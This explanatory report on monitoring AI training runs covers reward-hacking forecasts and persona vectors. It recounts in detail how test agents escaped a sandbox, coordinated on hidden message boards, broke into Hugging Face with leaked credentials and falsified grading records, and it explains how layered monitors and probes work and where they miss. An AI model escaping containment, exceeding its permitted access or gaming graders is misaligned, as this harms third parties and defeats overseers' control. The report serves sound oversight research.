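This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, so it didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. Staff tracked how often these mentions appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might double from 0.03% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. It also suspected a feedback loop,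 because staff reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training. In the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

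Using the word "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, so the four-month delay mattered little. The case is useful because the trait is so easy to measure. Counting a word needs no grader, and ChatGPT produces far more text than a statistical test would need. If the word had appeared in one in 10,000 answers (a hypothetical rate), detecting the 175% rise would have taken about 96,000 answers from each version. OpenAI still found the rise through complaints and one researcher's curiosity, because no test was failing and nobody had a reason to count the word.

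### Measuring drift inside the model

Measuring a rare trait by counting the answers that show it requires many answers, because most are recorded only as a "no". A model's activations provide a graded measurement for every answer, and they might shift slightly before misbehaviour is visible in many answers.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which measure a personality trait as a direction in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract such a vector from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The procedure has three main steps:

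1. From the description, generate two groups of responses, one in which the model shows the trait and one in which it does not.
2. Record the activations during each response and average them within each group.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector, v.

To monitor training, a developer runs a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint and calculates how far the average activations have moved in that direction:

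drift = (hₜ − h₀) · v / |v|

Here h₀ is the average at the first checkpoint, hₜ is the average at the current one, and |v| is the length of v.

Here is an invented example with only two activations. The averages are (7, 5) for sycophantic responses and (4, 1) for the others, so v is (3, 4) and its length is 5. During training, the model's average moves by (0.6, 0.8). The drift is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1, a fifth of the distance between the two groups' averages. If the model's average had moved by (0.8, −0.6) instead, it would have moved just as far, but the drift would be zero.

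A persona vector distinguishes those two changes, which an anomaly detector that measured only total distance would treat alike. This makes the vector better suited to monitoring a system that is supposed to change. The textbook also describes subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations to suppress a trait that further training has introduced. It cites researchers who extracted ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

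The method assumes that the direction continues to represent sycophancy as training proceeds. Training changes the network that produces the activations, so the model may eventually represent sycophancy in a different direction, and the old vector would then measure something else. To guard against this, a developer can extract the vector again at later checkpoints, compare it with the original, and periodically check that the measured drift still matches what graders find in the answers. Using the vector in the reward could make the vector less accurate, as happened with Wong and colleagues' probes.

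### Forecasting when hacking will take over

Trend tracking and persona vectors both need a run already under way. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run starts, when reward hacking will take over. They define its onset as the first training step where at least half the episodes contain a hack.

The researchers found that a model that hacks more at the start doesn't necessarily reach this point sooner. Onset also depends on the training recipe, including the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it varies between runs of the same recipe. The researchers therefore predict a range of likely onset times for each recipe.

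SimHack is a small simulator that ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each training task it stores three probabilities: that the model will solve the task correctly, hack it, or do something else. It then repeats two operations:

1. It picks the tasks that the recipe prescribes for the next step and draws random outcomes from their probabilities.
2. It updates the probabilities of all the tasks, including those it did not pick, because a model that earns a reward for a hack on one task becomes more likely to hack others.

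The strength of these effects comes from a few real training runs, called reference runs. The researchers recorded 325 runs in all, covering 33 recipes and over 19 million episodes, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version the model could supply its own tests, and in the other it could hardcode answers to tests it had seen.

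For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the results of eight recipes for the larger one. They ran each recipe ten times, using five runs to check the predictions and the other five to make competing predictions.

| Method | Error in the typical onset time | Correlation with the true ranking of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
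| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, a simulator fitted to a smaller model beat actual runs of the recipe in question. This is probably because onset varies so much by chance that five runs give only a rough idea of the typical time, whereas SimHack can average 100 simulations. Its advantage nearly disappeared for a more cautious estimate, the step by which a fifth of the runs will have reached onset, where the two methods' error scores were 7.9% and 8.3%.

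Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the tasks. In real training runs, models given four orders that it rated as promising began hacking 96.6% later on average than those given four ordinary orders, so a developer could train for almost twice as long before hacking began. The model also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. Starting with easy tasks, a common practice, made hacking begin earlier. This result probably has the same cause as Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduced hacking. An easy-first order leaves the hard tasks until late in the run, and on those tasks few honest solutions compete with hacks.

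A monitoring team could use a forecast like this to decide when to read more transcripts. But a hack is far advanced by the time it appears in half the episodes. In the earlier toy example, it reaches that point at update 73, whereas a monitor with 95% recall raises an alert at about update 25.

The forecasts also depend on reference runs with the same tasks and the same loophole, in which a program could already recognise the hack. If nobody has discovered a loophole, there is no hacking rate to simulate. Both models were small, so the results provide little evidence about whether a small model's run can predict a frontier model's.

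The *Beam Model Technical Report* takes a simpler approach to forecasting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of training reinforces a behaviour:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of episodes that contain the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage (how much higher those episodes score than the alternatives), and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 10% of episodes is reinforced ten times as strongly as one in 1% with the same advantage, so a rare behaviour grows slowly at first. Across 318 training runs, the developers could predict changes more accurately from a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward.

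### Finding the pressure behind a trait

A developer can know that sycophancy is rising without knowing what to fix. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research published the paper on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The researchers say that arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and that measurements would let people test them and remove the cause of a bad trait. They checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

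A separate group at the University of Cambridge worked out a similar kind of accounting. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the change in a trait during training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, the equation is

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

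where s is an answer's score for the trait and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering and score 1, and the rest score 0. A training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. The covariance of the multiplier ω and the score s is the average of ω × s, which is 0.24, minus the product of their averages, 1 × 0.2. The result is 0.04, which matches the rise of four percentage points.

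Under the equation, a trait can become more common even if the reward wasn't designed to favour it, as long as it occurs more often in answers that training reinforces for some other reason. The researchers call this hitchhiking. Their example from biology is a Soviet experiment in which scientists bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

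To test the equation on sycophancy, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts that each included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the suggestions were correct in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the run. They then gave the model 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when someone had suggested it.

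Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included none, the final effect was close to zero. This makes sense because a random suggestion among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying it has no advantage over guessing. In every condition, the total change calculated from the equation was within 0.033 of the directly measured change, on a scale where 1 means following every suggestion.

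The experiment resembles the GPT-4o case, but the rewards differed. OpenAI added a reward that sometimes favoured agreeable answers, whereas the model in the experiment became sycophantic even though its reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. Fixing the reward is therefore not always enough, and a developer may also have to change the tasks so that agreeing with the user is no longer a good way to get the right answer.

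The researchers also followed 15 features in the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes between steps. The features mostly stopped changing after three to five of the 20 steps, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. A developer who waited until step 20 to make a second measurement would have seen that the features had changed, but not when. The researchers froze the layers they measured to keep the features' meaning fixed, and they concede that freezing layers may be impractical in a real run.

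Soubki and colleagues say their equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them, since calculating ω requires the checkpoints before and after the step. The equation also can't show by itself which part of a mixed reward caused a change. A developer who records each reward signal separately can compare how each one scores answers with and without the trait, as OpenAI did for the goblins. In the earlier toy example for GPT-4o, this comparison would have shown that user feedback favoured flattery by 6 points before the combined reward did.

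The researchers suggest subtracting a trait's score from the reward. This would probably reduce the trait, but it would also train the model against the measurement.

### Traits that nobody chose to measure

Every method here requires someone to define a trait first. Persona vectors need a description of the trait, the Price equation needs a score for it, and SimHack needs a program that recognises the hack. A critic can reasonably object that these methods are most likely to miss the changes nobody thought to define.

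OpenAI had anticipated sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Its rules discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk, but it had no test for sycophancy that could delay a launch. Many failures may be similarly foreseeable, and a fixed set of prompts would catch them. The goblins are a better example of an unforeseen failure than the update, because it's difficult to imagine anyone proposing a test for them in advance.

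A developer can partly answer the objection by measuring many things at once. The activations that Soubki and colleagues examined can be separated into 32,768 features, of which they tracked 15. If a developer tested all of them at 5% significance, about 1,600 would appear to change at every checkpoint by chance alone. Dividing the 5% by the number of features removes nearly all these false alarms. It increases the number of answers needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% only about fourfold, from about 2,300 for one feature to about 9,400 for all 32,768. The same approach would work for the frequency of every word, and would very likely have flagged "goblin".

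The list would be long, though, because training is supposed to change the model, and thousands of features or words will have changed. Someone would still have to pick out the strange changes, such as a rise in "goblin", from the expected ones, such as more mentions of a new programming language. Sycophancy might not appear on a list of words, since a model can flatter people with ordinary vocabulary. The search would also miss changes that the chosen prompts don't bring out. A set without the Nerdy personality would have left out the setting that produced two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

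Open-ended reading can catch some of the remaining changes. A person or a language model reads answers to the same prompts from an old and a new checkpoint, without knowing which is which, and describes any differences in their own words. If several readers mention the same difference, the developer can write a test for it and run that test on the stored checkpoints to find out when the change began. OpenAI's testers made this kind of comparison informally when they said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off.

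## Warnings that did not stop a run: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to find out. People at OpenAI had noticed something beforehand, as they had with the GPT-4o update, but this time they had much stronger evidence than a feeling.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a piece of software, which it must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. It switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The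 rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The agents got out through unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied their software packages, and got into Hugging Face partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found one another on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

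### The warnings before the break-in

The behaviour began in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents for the file. Others found the note and added their own. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet for the first time.

Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what it did next, but training continued. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, so the other agents' messages were already there for that model to read when its training began.

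On 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They do not seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

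OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A likely reason is that agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a port sweep looks like normal behavior during the test.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package server, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found the administrator access. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and started a fresh copy, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

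By 5 July two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, the team in May and the responders in June. Yet the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about it or understand what it meant. They repaired the server that the agents had broken, and the agents resumed running with their behavior unchanged.

### Who noticed the break-in

The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours after first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday.

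Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its anomaly detection, in which a language model sorts through security records to separate real signals from noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company then used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It had to use an open model because the safety filters on commercial ones blocked requests containing records of an attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

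The attack was already fading by then. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR could not determine why, and neither investigation linked the stoppage to any monitoring at OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

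On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. The cause was a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. From this, OpenAI learned that its models were the intruder, and it told the public on 21 July.

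In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in and stopped it a week before OpenAI knew it was involved. The statement did not mention the sighting in May or the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which OpenAI described in its technical report on 26 August.

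### Three different faults

One fault was incomplete monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its large reinforcement-learning runs and most of its internal coding agents' work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, since they would have lowered the scores it was trying to measure, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reports to people.

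Reading even a small sample of the transcripts would have helped. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, then 4% of them used the message board, and by the rule of three, a random sample of 75 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including one from an agent that used it. Starting with transcripts from the hardest tasks would probably have been quicker. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

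OpenAI later had monitors read the transcripts of a training run that contributed to the persistent model. Probing of off-limits systems had increased during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, had risen sharply, which a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

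The decision of 27 June was an error of judgement. It doesn't look like alert fatigue, since the responders investigated the alarm and correctly traced it to a known test. But activity from a known test can still be dangerous, and here the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server instead of the software the test had given them.

The remaining fault, that odd behaviour had come to seem normal, is harder to prove. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but METR does not say whether the researchers knew this at the time or learned it from the investigation. OpenAI says that reward hacking is common, that most of the cheating involves things like finding answers on public websites, and that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut. Staff who see small cheats every day could easily see a message board as just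 another one. This is an interpretation that neither investigation states outright.

Wider monitoring coverage would have addressed the wrong fault on 27 June. The alert arrived and the right people read it, so a second monitor would only have sent them another alert.

### Where METR and OpenAI differ

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who received each alert and what they decided.

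OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American air-accident investigators get.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents could generate the flag for any task. They kept going because they believed a grader would check how they had obtained it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's shorter account of the same date partly agrees with METR. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have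 passed by submitting the flag. A monitor set to look only for stolen answers might have cleared an agent that already had its answer and was looking for information about the grader.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about whether agents tampered with the records used for grading. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had falsified the recorded result of an action. All of these falsifications were small, obvious trials. METR thought it was reading the same kind of record that a grader would use, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

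Both found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, but found little or no evidence that they were trying to fool people. METR also saw no attempt by the agents to disguise their chains of thought, which is a good argument for having a monitor read them.

### Would a monitor have paged someone in time?

OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitoring system, as deployed in late August, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It does not say which activity would have set off the alert. OpenAI's list of events allows a rough check:

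| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before Hugging Face's server first gave up data |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 |
| A new message board begins | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 |
| Agents run code on another outside system | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 |
| Agents share working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 |

An alert on any of the first three events would fit the claim. An alert on the credentials would fit only if the break-in is dated from the agents' first commands on a Hugging Face server. Those commands came about 11 hours after the first data leak.

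The claim has decent support. OpenAI tested its monitors on transcripts from the incident and found them very effective. The agents were also explicit in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope".

The monitor would also have had many chances. By about 02:00 on 9 July, more than two days before the break-in, 53 agents had posted on the main message board. Suppose a monitor catches only one such agent in ten. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of the 53 is

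1 − 0.9⁵³ ≈ 99.6%

The misses would probably not be independent, though. Anthropic's monitor kept accepting Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. METR saw something similar when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, as the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

A bigger problem is that the claim is about the August version of the monitor, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on an incident should be able to catch that incident, so the claim is weak evidence about how the July version would have done, and weaker evidence about how the August version will do on a failure that looks different.

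The claim also leaves out false alarms. In ExploitGym, nearly every transcript shows an agent planning an attack, so a useful monitor has to separate the hacking that the task allows from the hacking it doesn't. OpenAI published no false-positive rate with the claim. In a live test, staff would have had to pick the real alerts out from the false ones without knowing that a break-in was coming. (OpenAI has since replayed the incident through a newer system, which the next section covers.)

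After a page, someone still has to stop the run. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, which is far more notice than a day, but they let the agents continue. Whether the monitor would have prevented anything therefore depends at least as much on how staff would have responded as on the page itself.

### New rules for alerts and pauses

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers every use that involves tools.

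The monitors feed a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

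The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because it makes pausing the default when responders are in doubt. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders would have had to pause it, because the port sweep was real and they could not have dismissed it as a false positive.

The rule might not have applied to the June alert. OpenAI describes it as applying when the chain-of-thought monitors page someone, but this alert came from a network tool. The alert would also have had to count as severe, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours belong at which severity level.

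The rule will also delay runs. If a run triggered one false page a day and each led to a two-hour pause, it would lose about 8% of its time, and researchers would soon ask for a higher threshold. The incident itself caused much more delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Stopping everything was also difficult. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the persistent model's family, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still in use. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It has also promised to decide in advance who can stop a run, which teams must respond and who approves a restart. On 5 July, a rule requiring someone to ask why the agents had attacked the server before restarting them might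 have helped more than any monitor.

### Reporting misalignment to the public

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered in September. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

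On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to report. METR had already proposed going further. It wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to a deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

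The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to regulators, not the public, and an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, which for the Hugging Face break-in was 20 July, a week after it had ended.

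## OpenAI's layered monitoring system of October 2026

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had reported almost complete monitoring of its internal coding agents, though not of its evaluations. The company has since extended and rebuilt its monitoring. In March 2026, one strong model read nearly every coding transcript. The system described in October first runs a much cheaper check on everything, then uses expensive checks on a small share of cases.

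### One model reading everything

The March monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful models, to review 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, the commands it ran and their results. Tarre reported that the monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending and assigned it a category and a severity level. People then read the suspicious cases.

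In five months, about 1,000 of 10 million transcripts triggered moderate alerts, which is one in 10,000, or about seven a day. Many were triggered by staff deliberately testing the system. Even at two hours per alert, one person could investigate them all in a year. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

The monitor led to some useful repairs. In one case, an agent was refused access to something and kept looking for a way around the refusal. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this, and rewriting them made such incidents less common but did not end them. In another incident, an agent received hundreds of identical requests for the time and began to answer with instructions meant to hijack the sender, including one to delete the sender's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme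 confusion than a serious attack.

The evidence that the monitor worked was fairly thin. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees mostly report what is obvious. It also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, went unmonitored. On 10 million transcripts, that is up to 10,000, or ten times the number of alerts. The larger gap was activity outside coding traffic, which the percentage did not cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the escaped model because it underestimated what the model could do. Using estimates of a model's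 abilities to decide whether to monitor it is risky, because monitoring is one of the main ways a developer would learn that its estimate was wrong.

### Catching a problem before the session ends

A review that starts when a session ends works well for short sessions. But if an agent works for three days and goes wrong in the first hour, the alert arrives almost three days late.

In mid-2026, OpenAI paused and then restored a long-running model. Staff had asked the model to improve a public benchmark and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), found one, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other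 participants had already seen the method and used it.

The company then built a monitor that follows a session in real time and can pause it. It checks whether each action is allowed and where the series of actions is heading, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The user gets an alert and can let the work continue if the monitor was wrong. When staff replayed a small set of past failures with the new safeguards in place, the safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged every miss low-severity. A replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time, so this was only a rough test. The monitor's first version interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been tuning it since.

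In August the company announced classifiers that read a model's activations at every token. The target is an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity, whereas the March system's 30 minutes started when the session ended.

### Five stages from probe to person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response:

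| Stage | What it examines | What goes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: activation probes | The model's internal state while it works | Cases with a high score, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| Layer 1: reviewer | The text of those cases, read by a language model | Cases that look like real misbehaviour |
| Layer 2: investigative agent | One case in more depth | Cases that still look real |
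| Layer 3: automated investigation | The wider activity around the case | Findings for people to act on |
| Human response | The evidence so far | A decision, such as stopping the run |

Many transcripts are ambiguous to a reviewer that can't see anything else. Suppose a transcript shows an agent leaving a note on a package server. Whether that matters depends on what the agent was allowed to do and whether anyone else was reading the notes. A reviewing agent that can open other records can check the permissions, and a wider search could find the other agents using the same server. OpenAI's staff had failed to connect facts like these before the Hugging Face break-in.

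Such an investigation would take far too much computing to run on every transcript. The probes add almost no computing, so they can examine everything.

### How an activation probe works

For every token, a language model calculates thousands of activations in each of its layers. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

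p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer collects activations from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Software then adjusts w and b until p is high for the bad examples and low for the good ones. Training the probe doesn't change the monitored model.

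Here is an invented example with two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1:

| Token | Activations | w · h + b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.61, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this text.

A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token. If each layer has 4,096 activations, a simple probe on one layer adds about 8,000 operations, or one two-millionth of that total. A language model that reviews the transcript has to process every token again.

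Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then recorded activations from several layers of both versions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to convert the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a probe on each layer's features. The monitor averaged the probes' probabilities over all tokens and layers and flagged an answer if the average was at least 0.5.

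The researchers then trained versions of the models on data that was only partly reward hacking. The probes had not been trained on these versions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Share of reward hacking in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
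| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Encouragingly, probes trained only on the two extremes worked on the models in between. But F1 depends heavily on how common the hacks are. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.95, which beats two of the three results in the last row. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the probes would perform in a system where one transcript in 100,000 goes wrong. The labels are also crude. Every token from the version trained to hack counted as an example of hacking, even in innocent sentences, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise which version was writing.

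When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the probe signal differed between them. Llama's readings peaked early and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late when the training data contained little reward hacking and were steadier when it contained a lot. A monitor that checked only the start of the reasoning would do much better on Llama than on Qwen, which is a good reason to read every token, as OpenAI's classifiers do.

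A monitor that reads every token has to combine the results. Suppose ten tokens in a 500-token answer have a probability of 0.95 and the rest have 0.05. The average is only 0.07, so a monitor that averages would miss the answer. Flagging based on the single highest token would catch it, but if each harmless token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, 39% of harmless 500-token answers would also be flagged. In a transcript of a million tokens, a false alarm would be practically certain. A developer can compromise by averaging over short stretches and flagging based on the highest average.

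### Why a random 5% goes forward as well

The random sample is meant to measure what the probes miss, which OpenAI could not find out if the reviewer saw only what the probes had flagged.

Suppose there are 10 million transcripts and the probes flag 2% of them, or 200,000. The random sample is 5% of the other 9.8 million, or 490,000, so the reviewer reads 690,000 in all. If the reviewer finds five real failures in the random sample, there are probably about 5 / 0.05 = 100 among all the unflagged transcripts.

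This estimate is rough because it is based on only five failures. By the usual statistical method, the 95% range is about 30 to 230. If the developer had sampled 1% instead, it would have expected to find one failure and might easily have found none.

The developer can also estimate the recall of the probes. If the flagged transcripts contained 400 real failures, the probes caught about 400 of 500, or 80%. This estimate holds even if the reviewer misses some failures, as long as it misses the same proportion in both groups. The estimate would be too high if the reviewer and the probes tend to miss the same failures, because neither count would include them.

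The sample is unlikely to catch any one failure that the probes miss, because 95 of those 100 failures stay unread. It is much more likely to catch a failure that keeps recurring. Even if the probes had missed all 53 of the agents that posted on the main message board before the Hugging Face break-in was under way, a 5% sample would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The missed cases that the sample finds are also valuable as new training examples, because the current probes can't recognise cases like them.

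### What it costs

Some invented costs show how much computing the order of the checks saves. One unit is the computing needed to produce an average transcript.

| Check | Transcripts examined | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer | 690,000 | 0.3 | 207,000 |
| Investigative agent | 3,450 | 3 | 10,350 |
| Wider investigation | 345 | 30 | 10,350 |

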